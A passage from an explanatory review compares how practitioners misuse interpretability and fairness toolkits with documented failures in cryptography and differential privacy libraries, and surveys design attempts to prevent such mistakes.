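Correlation between features reduced the reliability of explanations more than any other property of the data. The design made this partly inevitable, because the correlation was set to 1 in a third of the data sets. One feature was then an exact copy of another, and nobody could tell from the data which copy had the effect.

The Rashomon effect also suggests a practical check of training several models of similar accuracy and comparing their explanations. In the shop example, the explanation for a model based on the couriers' records would point to lateness instead of the address, and the conflict would prompt someone to investigate. The more the models agreed on the ranking of features, the closer SHAP's ranking was to the truth (a correlation of 0.79). Agreement was a much weaker guide to whether SHAP had the direction of a feature's effect right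 (0.33).

It is less clear whether averaging the explanations of several models helps. Wang and colleagues write in the main text that averaging improved SHAP's results for direction, but they report in the appendix that it made those results significantly worse.

They recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find features that might matter, then estimated the effects of those features with a causal inference method.

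### How researchers evaluate explanations

If specialists rarely test whether explanations help people, practitioners have little evidence to guide their choice of tool. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have kept inventing explanation methods without settling what an explanation is for or how to tell whether it works. To support this, they had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from six recent editions of three leading machine-learning conferences.

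| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test whether explanations reflect the model accurately | 56% |
| Define explainability or interpretability formally | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. The answers covered 20 different questions, so there was only about one check per question. The figure for user studies is therefore almost unverified, although it was consistent across the six conferences, at 9% to 11% for each. The sample left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. It also contained about twice as many papers on models designed to be readable as on post-hoc explanations, so the percentages don't describe research on tools like SHAP in particular.

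Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and focused on the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

| Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Wanted to understand patterns in data | 20 |
| Wanted to debug or improve a model | 18 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
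| Chose a method because it was popular | 16 |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 |
| Didn't know how to check the quality of explanations | 15 |
| Said the method helped significantly or moderately | 26 |

The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, with 20 people each. Wang and colleagues warn about using explanations to understand data, although some respondents may have followed up their explanations with proper tests. The 26 satisfied users are also hard to interpret, because 15 of the 34 couldn't check whether an explanation was any good. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

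The survey's 34 respondents are often called practitioners, but 24 worked in academia and only six in industry. The survey is therefore better evidence that people close to the research lack a way to check explanations than that people in companies do.

### Fairness libraries in public code

Code shows which functions a developer called, which few people could list accurately in an interview. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub in March 2025 for projects using any of 13 fairness libraries, including Fairlearn and AIF360. They found 1,885 candidates, but many only mentioned a library, imported it without using it, or used unrelated software with the same name. Removing these and some others left 204 projects.

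The researchers classified 144 of the projects (71%) as learning or exploration, such as tutorials and trials of a library's features. They judged that the other 60 addressed real-world problems, such as approving credit or predicting which patients would stay in care.

This division is unreliable in both directions. The researchers excluded real-world projects with only one contributor, which lowered the real-world share, but some of the 60 may be coursework. A code comment in one project, which predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, sounds like a question from an assignment: "Is there significant bias in your model for either race or gender?"

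A larger gap is that companies seldom publish the code behind their products. A bank could run Fairlearn on every new credit model without leaving a trace on GitHub. Das and colleagues found that the number of fairness projects had grown, but they acknowledge that the number of machine-learning projects overall had grown too, so the share devoted to fairness may not have risen.

Developers who use a fairness library don't always measure fairness with it. In 50 of the 60 real-world projects, developers relied on what Das and colleagues call utility metrics. These include basic counts, such as the number of false positives, that a developer can use to compare groups. Only ten projects directly used a ready-made group metric such as demographic parity. Das and colleagues also describe one repository whose developer used a fairness library only to convert data, which had no effect on fairness.

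None of the 60 projects used the libraries' metrics for individuals or for subgroups defined by several attributes. Separate checks by sex and by race can miss a model that treats Black women badly if its overall results for women and for Black people look acceptable.

Das and colleagues reproduce code from a project on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police without mentioning that it contains a mistake. The developer subtracted 0.5 from the disparate-impact ratio and took the absolute value, apparently to measure the distance from parity, but parity is a ratio of 1. By this measure, a model that gives both groups the favorable result equally often scores 0.5, while one that gives it to one group half as often as to the other scores a seemingly perfect 0.

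The developer also set 1 as the favorable outcome in a column about weapon possession. If 1 means that the police cited a weapon as a reason for using force, that outcome is not favorable for the person involved.

In an interview, this developer could have truthfully said that they measured disparate impact with AIF360 and then applied a mitigation method. The problem is visible only in the code, but the code doesn't show whether the developer misunderstood the ratio, copied the line from somewhere else or mistyped a number. Each of these would need a different remedy.

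### What developers ask about

GitHub also hosts discussions where users report problems and ask questions. Das and colleagues collected 4,212 posts and comments about 11 of the libraries, used software to group them by the words they share, and sorted the resulting groups into ten topics.

Many posts were about bugs and installation. In posts about more basic difficulties, users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own situation, asked for opinions on which method to use, or didn't know how to check the results after applying a mitigation method. Researchers found much the same gaps in interviews, but here people raised them unprompted.

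The discussions include posts by the libraries' own developers, so the frequency of a topic doesn't show how many users had trouble with it. They also leave out people who don't realize they need help, such as someone who mistakenly believes that 0.5 means parity.

Sesari and colleagues (2024) analyzed software professionals' posts about fairness on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but their study provides little evidence about how people use fairness toolkits. *It is Giving Major Satisfaction* (2024) says most of the concerns they found were about fair procedures, such as how employers allocate work, interview candidates and review performance. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) likewise describes the study as being about fairness in the workplace.

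### Whose work the toolkits assume

A toolkit's instructions show what its designers expected users to know and be able to do. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) analyzed the text of 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates found in 2021. The 27 included Fairlearn and AIF360 as well as checklists, discussion cards and guides for community groups. Technology companies produced 16 of them.

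Wong and colleagues found that many toolkits recommended that teams involve people with different backgrounds, including those whom a system might harm, but that most of the practical support was for individual developers and data scientists working on models. The toolkits that named groups to involve gave no guidance on how to identify the right people or work with them. Microsoft's Community Jury, a guide to consulting affected people, advises teams to "bring on a neutral user researcher to ensure everyone is heard" but doesn't explain what would make a researcher neutral.

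Toolkit designers also tended to assume that users could act on what they found. Deon, for example, adds an ethics checklist to a project. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a guidance tool because it prompts discussion without calculating anything. Deon's creators say it is for "developers that have influence over how data science gets done." Many practitioners in the interview studies lacked that influence. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources to help employees organize and gain more power over these decisions.

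These gaps are more serious in a guide to consultation than in a code library, because a guide that tells a team to consult the public should explain how.

Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety, so their findings don't show how common each assumption is. Each of the three researchers closely read a third of the toolkits, and then they analyzed the extracts together. They already knew of gaps between what companies say and do about ethics, and they acknowledge that this led them to look for similar gaps in the toolkits.

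Reading the documentation also can't show whether it changes what users do. According to one toolkit's documentation, its report "will evaluate the current model as fair" if the model passes every metric. That could encourage the box-ticking that Balayn and colleagues observed. IBM, by contrast, warns in AIF360's documentation that the toolkit's metrics "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations." But this warning may have little effect on someone who opens the documentation only to copy the code.

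## How the failures compare with those found in security tools

A programmer who encrypts customers' bank details is in much the same position as a practitioner who uses SHAP or Fairlearn. Both use libraries written by specialists, usually without being specialists themselves, and their code may run without an error but still not do its job. Usable-security research grew out of studies of ordinary people trying to encrypt email and later included programmers. Its researchers could usually classify a piece of code as secure or insecure, which gave them an advantage over researchers who study interpretability and fairness.

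### Encryption mistakes in Android apps

For *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues wrote a program that searches compiled apps for violations of six basic rules of encryption, and ran it on apps from Google's app store. Of the 11,748 apps that used encryption and that the program could analyze, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

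The most common violation involved the cipher's mode. Many ciphers encrypt data in blocks of fixed size, often 16 bytes, and the mode determines how they handle a message of several blocks. Electronic codebook (ECB) mode encrypts identical blocks to identical output under the same key. If a clinic's app uses it to store each patient's test result in one block, all the negative results look the same in the encrypted file, so a thief who knows that one patient tested negative can find everyone else who did.

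Egele and colleagues found ECB mode in 7,656 apps. In 5,656 of these, the programmer had named only a cipher, and Android's library used ECB by default. The documentation didn't mention this default, so a programmer who picked a respected cipher could get an unsafe mode without knowing that modes existed.

Another common mistake was writing the encryption key into the app, where anyone can extract it. One game with at least 50 million installations did this, and the researchers used the key to decrypt the game's network traffic.

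The study examined software that companies had released, which nobody has been able to do on this scale for fairness toolkits. But breaking a rule doesn't always create a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) point out in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that earlier studies reported misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps without examining how valid or severe the findings were. Another team reverse-engineered 28 apps flagged by a different checking program and found that 14 were vulnerable to attack, according to Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*. That sample is too small to correct the 88% figure, but it suggests that attackers could exploit a much smaller share of apps.

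### Where programmers get their code

The app study couldn't show why programmers made these mistakes. In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) tested one suspected cause, the sources that programmers consult. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) later described the experiment in a magazine article.

The researchers gave 54 people with Android experience four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. Every task could be solved securely or insecurely. One task was to store a user's login details, which a programmer could do privately or in a place where other apps could read them. The researchers divided the participants into groups of 13 or 14 and let each group use only certain sources.

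| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Android documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site | 35 | 18 | 17 |

The Stack Overflow group and the official documentation group produced the same number of secure solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, while the documentation group more often failed to finish. The result is usually summarized as Stack Overflow making code less secure, because only 51% of its group's working solutions were secure, compared with 86% for the documentation group. An unfinished feature can't leak passwords, but an employer with a deadline might well think the Stack Overflow group did better.

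Participants who could use any resource all looked at the official documentation. As time ran out, they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow instead, and their results resembled those of the group restricted to Stack Overflow. Of the 41 relevant Stack Overflow pages that participants visited, 20 contained ready-made code. Ten of those offered only insecure code, and just three of the ten discussed the security implications. Some participants knowingly copied insecure code, including one who said, "I know this is a very bad idea."

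The instructions deliberately left out security, and in 79% of the tasks participants never mentioned it while thinking aloud. Most participants were students. The 14 who had worked as programmers finished slightly more tasks but did no better on security.

### The argument for making safe use easy

Green and Smith argued in *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016) that designers of encryption libraries should treat ordinary programmers, not cryptographers, as their main users. Many designers assumed that programmers were experts who ought to know better. Green and Smith considered this unreasonable because a typical software engineer can't be expected to know every pitfall of cryptography.

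*Usable Crypto APIs*, from the German university H-BRS, summarizes ten recommendations for cryptography libraries. Incorrect use should produce a visible error, and defaults should be safe and unambiguous. A library should also fit the way programmers already work and be usable without its documentation. Ideally, other software would handle the encryption, so that most programmers never had to work with it directly.

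These recommendations are argued for but not tested. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested the general idea by comparing five Python libraries, three of which were presented as easy to use. They recruited programmers through GitHub and randomly assigned each one a library. To give participants a reason to care about security, they described an app for people gathering sensitive information in dangerous places. The results cover 256 participants.

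The simplified libraries did lead to safer code. For tasks in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, the odds that a working solution was secure were 11 to 25 times as high with these libraries as with PyCrypto, the most popular library. For example, a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) would rise to about 83% if the odds were 19 times as high.

The most secure library, Keyczar, was also one of the hardest to use. Its 37 users had 91 tasks between them and produced 23 working solutions, 18 of which were secure. A percentage based only on working code makes a library look better than it is when few people can get it to work. Many of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part had also dropped out before these results were counted, and significantly more left when assigned Keyczar than when assigned PyCrypto.

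A simple interface also protected people only on the tasks it covered. The library cryptography.io has a simple layer for common jobs and a low-level layer, which its designers labeled "hazmat," for everything else. Its users did well with the simple layer and much worse on tasks that needed the low-level one. The simplified libraries Keyczar and PyNaCl had no easy way to store a key safely, so people improvised. Checking a server's certificate, which proves its identity, was the hardest task. Only 22% of attempts worked, and none was secure.

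Examples also influenced users of security tools. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, a weak cipher that the library's documentation discouraged. Nine of them cited blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code.

After the tasks, participants saw their code again and said whether they thought it was secure. In 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the programmer wrongly thought the code was secure. The 396 include the solutions that were secure, so the rate among insecure solutions alone must have been higher. Neither the choice of library nor a background in security significantly predicted this mistake, so the study doesn't show that the simplified libraries prevented it.

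### Usability tests of differential privacy tools

Some researchers have run the same kind of test on software that protects the data used in analysis and machine learning. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the results of an analysis would be nearly as likely with any one person's data as without it. Software usually achieves this by adding random noise to the results. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values give more privacy.

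*Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (Ngong, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) studied 24 people with data science experience, who each tried one of four tools. Half were experts in differential privacy. Participants had an hour to use records of visits to a restaurant to calculate the number of visits on each weekday and the total and average time visitors spent there.

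| Tool (six users each) | Result | Usability rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPrivLib | Everyone finished all three tasks, but every answer to the second and third violated differential privacy | 63.9 |
| Tumult Analytics | Five people finished all three tasks, and every finished solution was correct | 57.6 |
| PipelineDP | Everyone finished the first task, and most finished solutions were correct | 54.5 |
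| OpenDP | Nobody finished the second or third task, but the finished solutions to the first were correct | 38.2 |

*Evaluating the usability of differential privacy tools with data practitioners* reports the figure of five for Tumult Analytics as 83%. The figure comes from Tumult Labs, which makes the tool.

People gave the highest rating to the tool with which all of them broke the privacy guarantee. Their mistake involved a setting called sensitivity, the most that one person's data could change the answer. The noise must be large enough to hide a change of that size, and a standard method sets its scale to the sensitivity divided by ε.

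Suppose one visitor could add up to 600 minutes to a total, and the analyst wants ε = 0.4. The noise should have a scale of 600 / 0.4 = 1,500 minutes. If the analyst enters the sensitivity as 60 instead of 600, the scale is only 150, and the true ε is 600 / 150 = 4. The analyst intended that no result would be more than about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as likely with a person's data as without it, but the actual limit is about 55 times (e^4). The program runs normally, and its answer looks better than one with the correct amount of noise because it has only a tenth as much.

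DiffPrivLib couldn't catch this because all six users did the critical step, calculating their totals, in pandas, a popular Python library for data, and used DiffPrivLib only to add the noise. Participants liked being able to work this way, which also follows Green and Smith's advice to fit programmers' habits. Tumult Analytics also resembled software that people knew, but it could block violations because it required them to put the data inside special objects.

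Knowing the theory didn't prevent the mistake. Three of the six DiffPrivLib users were experts, and some were uneasy about their settings but still couldn't get them right. The six also improved more than any other group on a short quiz about differential privacy, from 15 correct answers out of 24 before the tasks to 20 afterwards, though a handout and a tutorial probably account for much of that gain.

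Six people per tool is too few to estimate success rates reliably, and Ngong and colleagues ran no statistical tests. However, a mistake that all six users made on two tasks is hard to attribute to individual carelessness.

### Why companies don't defend their models

Attackers can also target machine-learning models with adversarial inputs, which they have altered, often only slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. For example, an altered picture can make a face-recognition system accept an impostor. Researchers have published many defenses, but few companies use them.

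Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and others who had built or supplied data for models in companies. They found three main barriers:

- Practitioners had little reason to learn about these attacks. Their projects and training almost never required it, and most of the available material was in research papers.
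- They couldn't assess the risk. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release or considered doing so, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards.
- Their companies made defenses hard to adopt. Nobody had clear responsibility for protecting the model, and machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other.

The researchers recruited participants through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and didn't try to measure how common each barrier was. But other studies had similar findings. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which covered 28 organizations, many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch were already secure against adversarial attacks. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Nine of the 15 people interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial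 Machine Learning* (2021) believed that techniques they already used worked as defenses.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that the number of defenses depended on whether an organization had faced threats or expected to become a target. Holstein and colleagues found that fairness work in product teams was similarly reactive.

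A company can reasonably decide to leave out a defense after weighing its drawbacks. Mink and colleagues explain that many published defenses failed once attackers adapted to them, and that those with formal guarantees often make a model less accurate. But most of these interviewees had never weighed such drawbacks.

### Comparing the failures one by one

In the table below, a strong match means researchers have measured the same failure in both fields. A partial match means the behavior is similar, but the evidence from one field is limited or doesn't show the same thing.

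| Failure | Security and privacy tools | Interpretability tools and fairness toolkits | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confidence | Programmers wrongly believed that 78 of 396 working solutions were secure | Data scientists noticed faults in the data 11 times out of 44, but rated their understanding of the plots 5.6 out of 7 | Strong |
| Copied examples | Nine of the 11 people who chose a weak cipher cited posts with insecure code | Most of the 11 people in the tutoring study copied fairness code from tutorials or documentation | Partial |
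| Defaults accepted unexamined | 5,656 apps got an unsafe mode from the default | One SHAP user was puzzled by the default log-odds but carried on | Partial |
| Output misread | No counterpart in the encryption studies; one clear case with a privacy tool | About half of the descriptions of the score axis were wrong | Absent for encryption, partial for privacy tools |
| Responsibility assumed to lie with someone else | Analysts expected machine-learning libraries to be secure already | Few people knew who was responsible for fairness in their organization | Partial |

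False confidence is the closest match because its cause is so similar in both kinds of tool. Insecure encryption still produces scrambled text, and a model trained on false ages still produces a tidy plot, so the user sees no sign that anything is wrong. A tool's reputation also adds to this confidence. Several of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted a tool because it was popular, and the title of a 2024 study of people who use differential privacy libraries, *I inherently just trust that it works*, quotes one user.

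Copying looks much the same in both fields, and people in both give time pressure as a reason. But the Android experiment varied people's sources and measured the effect on their code, which none of the fairness studies has done. Android programmers copied from a forum that the library's designers didn't control, whereas people in the tutoring study often copied the toolkits' own examples. Fairness toolkit designers can therefore change what these users copy by editing the documentation, although they can't know which metric will suit each user's problem.

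There is little evidence on defaults in interpretability and fairness toolkits, because researchers have mostly studied the choices people made rather than the settings they left unchanged. Five people in the tutoring study switched from regression to classification because the toolkits supported classification better. They knew they were changing their plan, so this doesn't show that people accept defaults without knowing they have a choice.

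People are meant to read SHAP's output but not encrypted text, so misreading has no real counterpart in encryption, and security research offers little guidance for designing SHAP plots. Differential privacy is a closer comparison because the user sees a result. One expert using PipelineDP labeled the groups with text instead of numbers, got only zeros, and took them for a "very noisy" answer. The participant in Kaur and colleagues' study who accepted the spike at age 38 also didn't look for an error.

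The failures match only partly on responsibility, because people in the fairness interviews disagreed about who was responsible, and several had taken the job on themselves. The security analysts who trusted PyTorch are closer to the survey participants who expected SHAP to check for social bias automatically. Both groups assumed the software was already doing something it wasn't built to do.

### Where the analogy breaks down

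Security researchers can often prove that code is wrong without knowing what it is for. In one standard test, an attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives one of them back encrypted, and has to say which it was. Against ECB mode, the attacker submits one message made of two identical blocks and another made of two different blocks. If the encrypted blocks match, it was the first message. The attacker is right every time, so Egele and colleagues could call the mode insecure whether they found it in a game or a password manager.

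Fairness metrics have no such test. Whether the model in the earlier hiring example is unfair depends on whether past managers judged applicants fairly, which a program can't determine by inspecting the code.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because security also involves judgment. Passwords make weak encryption keys, so programs strengthen them by repeating a calculation many times. Egele and colleagues accepted 1,000 repetitions, while the experiment with five libraries required 10,000, so the same app could pass in one study and fail in the other. Differential privacy leaves even more to judgment. It is possible to prove mathematically that an analyst has broken a guarantee of ε = 1.2, but not that 1.2 was the right choice. When Ngong and colleagues asked how strong the protection in their tasks had been, one participant said "very strong" and another thought ε should have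 been 0.5 or lower.

Some fairness code, on the other hand, is wrong regardless of anyone's idea of justice. The developer who measured a disparate-impact ratio's distance from 0.5 instead of 1 made this kind of error, as did anyone who copied a hiring example and left "passed" as the favorable outcome when the aim was to find failing students. The analogy with security works well for these mistakes, where the code doesn't carry out the chosen goal, but badly for disputes about the goal itself.

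Interpretability tools pose an additional problem, because people can read an explanation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The manager in the online shop example would do this by treating a correct SHAP value as the reason customers left. A programmer makes a similar mistake by encrypting a file correctly and leaving the key beside it. A better library can store the key for the programmer, but SHAP can't establish why customers leave, because the answer may not be in the data.

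### What this means for safe defaults

A default is safe if it suits nearly everyone who doesn't know there is a choice. Encryption can have such a default, because someone who has never heard of modes almost certainly doesn't need ECB and would be better served by a mode that starts each message with fresh random data. Egele and colleagues recommended changing the default from ECB, though they noted that this could break existing software.

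No fairness metric meets the condition. Enforcing demographic parity could deny tutoring to failing students, as in the earlier school example, while enforcing equal opportunity would reproduce any prejudice in the historical records. Either default would determine who gets what, and the user might not notice.

Designers could instead provide no default and make the user choose. Egele and colleagues similarly proposed banning encryption function calls that don't state a mode. A fairness toolkit could require the user to name a metric and the favorable outcome before it runs. This would at least make the choice visible in the code, where a colleague could question it. But a hurried user may copy the value in the first example. AIF360 already makes users name the privileged group for its disparate-impact ratio, and they can still name the wrong one. Strictness can also drive people away, as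 OpenDP's low completion rate and rating suggest.

Safe defaults are easier to find for settings that don't depend on a disputed goal. A toolkit could always print the number of people used to calculate each rate, so that readers can see how weak the evidence is for a gap based on 12 students. SHAP could always label the axis with its unit and show the average prediction that the values are measured from. Neither change favors a particular definition of fairness or reading of a plot.

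Green and Smith's advice that misuse should cause a visible error is harder to apply when the fault is in the data, because the user hasn't misused anything. In the case of the false ages, a separate check could still warn that the data contain far more people aged 38 than 37 or 39. Even without explaining the cause, the warning would give the practitioner a reason to look for it.

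## Attempts to make the tools easier to use correctly, and their results

Designers have tried to prevent these mistakes with interactive charts, simpler software, guided choices, checklists and deliberate delays. Most of their tests measured whether people could complete a task with the new design and whether those people liked it. Such results are weak evidence of whether a design prevents mistakes, because many people in the earlier studies were confident about plots they had misread.

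### Exploring a model interactively

Gamut, a 2019 interactive display for generalized additive models, has three linked views. One shows the curve for each feature, above a histogram of how many records have each value. Another breaks a single prediction into each feature's contribution. The last is a table of the data that users can sort and filter. Pointing at a curve shows what the prediction would be if that feature had a different value.

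Some of this would help with problems data scientists had in the 2020 contextual inquiry. A button puts all the curves on the same scale, so users don't have to compare bars drawn to different scales. With the altered census data, the histogram would show a tall bar at age 38 directly below the spike. Users can also compare two predictions side by side. In one example, a model valued two houses at $190,606 and $188,620, but the quality of the building added $22,295 to the first price and took $14,340 off the second. Other features offset most of that difference.

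Gamut's designers invited 200 randomly chosen data scientists at a large technology company to try it, and 12 took part. Half had only a year's experience with machine learning. After a tutorial, each person explored two models while thinking aloud, guided by about ten questions on each. All 12 answered the questions successfully. One noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a chart added up to a sizable part of the prediction. Looking only at the top few features, a common shortcut, would have misled them.

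Participants liked Gamut, giving the display and its parts average ratings of 6.0 to 6.7 out of 7, and all of them wanted to use it on their own data. But the designers saw that participants were eager to rationalize an explanation without first asking whether it was correct. The designers had planted no faults in the data and had no comparison group using static plots, so the study can't show whether Gamut made anyone more accurate.

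The 2024 experiment with 119 practitioners compared interactive dashboards with static plots and found that the dashboards did not improve accuracy. These dashboards were different software from Gamut. Their users worked online and spent an average of 40 to 55 seconds on each question, whereas Gamut's users had about 90 seconds per question in a laboratory session. The extra time and supervision may have helped Gamut's users as much as the display did.

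### Explanations without code

Another approach is to remove the need for programming. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added explanations to DashAI, free software that lets people train models through menus. Users can rank features by how much the model's performance drops when the software shuffles that feature's values. They can also plot how the predicted probability changes with one feature, or use KernelSHAP to explain a single prediction.

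Ten novices and ten experts tried the software in sessions of about an hour. All 20 produced and analyzed the ranking, 18 managed the plot of one feature, 16 managed KernelSHAP, and 18 completed a comparison of the three methods. These are good results for usability, but each task combined generating an explanation with interpreting it, so the success rates don't show how well people understood the charts or whether they recognized what a chart leaves out. Lay users in the study by Xuan and colleagues found the second much harder than the first.

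Participants rated the explanations favorably, with a median of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for the other six qualities, including completeness and trust. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, although the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.082). Novices usually can't check whether an explanation is accurate, so their high ratings for accuracy are little evidence that the explanations were accurate.

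Abarca and colleagues write that the explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the system's behavior, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't establish an improvement. The trust questionnaire also had low internal consistency, meaning answers to related questions didn't agree well.

Simpler software could bring explanations to people who would never have installed SHAP. But in the 2024 experiment, practitioners without ready-made plots scored higher than those who had them, which suggests that making explanations easier to produce doesn't necessarily make people better at using them.

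### Guided choice of fairness metrics

Most participants in the tutoring study copied their fairness code, including the choice of metric, from an example. A tool can instead guide users through choosing a metric step by step. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for people without AI expertise and tested it on a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad.

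Participants first selected and ranked the features on which they thought the model should treat people fairly. For each feature, they chose one of eight metrics or described their own, and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. The tool explained each metric and its strengths and limitations in plain language, and showed the calculation using individual applicants. Finally, participants could change their priorities.

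The researchers recruited 30 people and analyzed the choices of 26. Between them, these 26 paired features with metrics 128 times.

| Metric | Question it answers | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Would this person get the same rating if only this feature were different? | 31 |
| Custom | The participant's own definition, usually a combination of other metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Are people with good credit equally likely to get a good rating in each group? | 20 |
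| Conditional statistical parity | Are the groups equally likely to get a good rating when other relevant features are the same? | 18 |
| Consistency | Do similar people get similar ratings? | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Are the groups treated equally both among people with good credit and among people with bad credit? | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Are the groups equally likely to get a good rating? | 0 |

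Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features and gave reasons connected to lending. This is much closer to what toolkit designers hope for than copying an example. The result is also encouraging because the participants had no technical training, and many practitioners want to involve the people a model affects.

But participants had a lot of help, and far more time than those in the tutoring study. Sessions lasted about 110 minutes, including an average of 55 spent choosing metrics and limits. A researcher sat with each person, introduced each task, played a short video about it and answered questions about the procedure and the software, but not about which choice was fairer. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the effect of this guidance from that of having more time and a patient listener. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one sessions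 are impractical on a large scale.

The evidence on understanding is also weaker than the evidence on engagement. The researchers concluded from participants' comments that everyone had understood the metrics correctly, but did not give a scored test. At least one participant, who combined counterfactual fairness with consistency, seems to have misunderstood them, thinking that "if we do one of these things another metric will also come true." Satisfying one does not guarantee the other. Suppose a bank gives a good rating only to people with at least £1,000 in savings. The rating satisfies counterfactual fairness because changing only an applicant's gender never changes it, but it violates consistency because two otherwise identical people with £999 and £1,001 get different ratings.

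The analysis also left out some of the people and remarks most relevant to a known misunderstanding, that deleting a column such as gender is enough to make a model fair. Three of the 26 participants wanted to exclude such features from the model's training, as did seven of the 11 practitioners in the tutoring study. The researchers set the three participants' remarks aside because they concerned the model's inputs rather than its results. They excluded four other people entirely for judging fairness by whether the model used the right features to assess who could afford a loan. These exclusions made sense for a study of how people assess results, but a guided tool will also have to deal with users who have this misunderstanding.

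Participants set strict limits, often below 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that the researchers describe as common among AI experts. For equalized odds between foreign workers and others, the average limit was 3.2%. The test data contained only 200 applicants. In a group of 25 people, changing one decision shifts the selection rate by four percentage points, which could push a model over a limit that strict. A guided tool therefore also needs to explain how much fairness measures can vary by chance.

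The software scored 61.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, below the usual benchmark of 68, and nine people said the metrics took a lot of time and effort to understand. Most participants still felt confident using the software and said they would like to use it often.

### Checklists

A checklist can prompt practitioners to consider questions that no metric covers, before anyone has written code. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people about their current work, then held 27 workshops in which practitioners marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes.

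Madaio and colleagues knew that checklists had failed in other fields when their designers didn't involve the people who would use them. Airline crews skipped or combined items that seemed redundant and so missed critical actions, and surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Practitioners told them that a fairness checklist would have to fit the way they already worked, so the final version covers a product's development from the first idea to monitoring after release.

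Practitioners hoped that a checklist would make it safer to raise fairness concerns, which could give someone a reputation for holding up the product. If the company required everyone to consider fairness, nobody would have to be the "annoying squeaky wheel," as one participant put it. Making fairness work a formal step could also secure time and money for it when good intentions could not.

Participants feared that teams would tick the boxes on a fairness checklist and consider the product fair. One recalled that people had treated security checklists this way. The checklist therefore asks teams to "scrutinize" their plans for harm to particular groups and to define their own criteria, instead of specifying a metric or a passing score. This makes it harder to satisfy mechanically, but a team that doesn't understand fairness metrics could still define an unsuitable one.

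Companies then have to adapt the checklist to their own products. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organizations to do this while thinking aloud. Three had already used this checklist and one had used Deon. Most of the others described what they would do, so the study is better evidence of the work they expected than of the results.

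Participants expected that adapting the checklist would take a lot of work. Someone would have to add industry rules, such as those on medical privacy, and fit the questions into existing reviews so that colleagues didn't tire of another form. They would also have to turn broad questions into tasks. One practitioner loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected whoever received it to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Participants usually thought a project or product manager should do this work, though employers seldom recognized it, and they were unsure who would decide whether an item was complete.

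The discussion itself could be useful. The practitioner who had used Deon described a team that discussed at the start of a project whether to include race or gender. When someone later questioned the decision to keep those columns, the team could point back to its reason: "otherwise we don't know what the disparate effect is." Seven people in the tutoring study missed this point. This is one person's account, but it shows how a well-timed question could prevent a specific mistake.

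The 2020 study shows what practitioners wanted from a checklist, and the 2024 study shows why publishing one is not enough. Neither measured whether teams with the checklist built fairer products or made fewer mistakes than teams without it.

### Making people think before they look

Some designs slow people down to stop them from accepting the first plausible answer. According to *Better Together?* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with people who made decisions with an AI system's advice. The system showed its advice only on request, after a wait, or after people had made their own prediction. These designs improved the decisions that people and the AI system made together, but people disliked using the interface.

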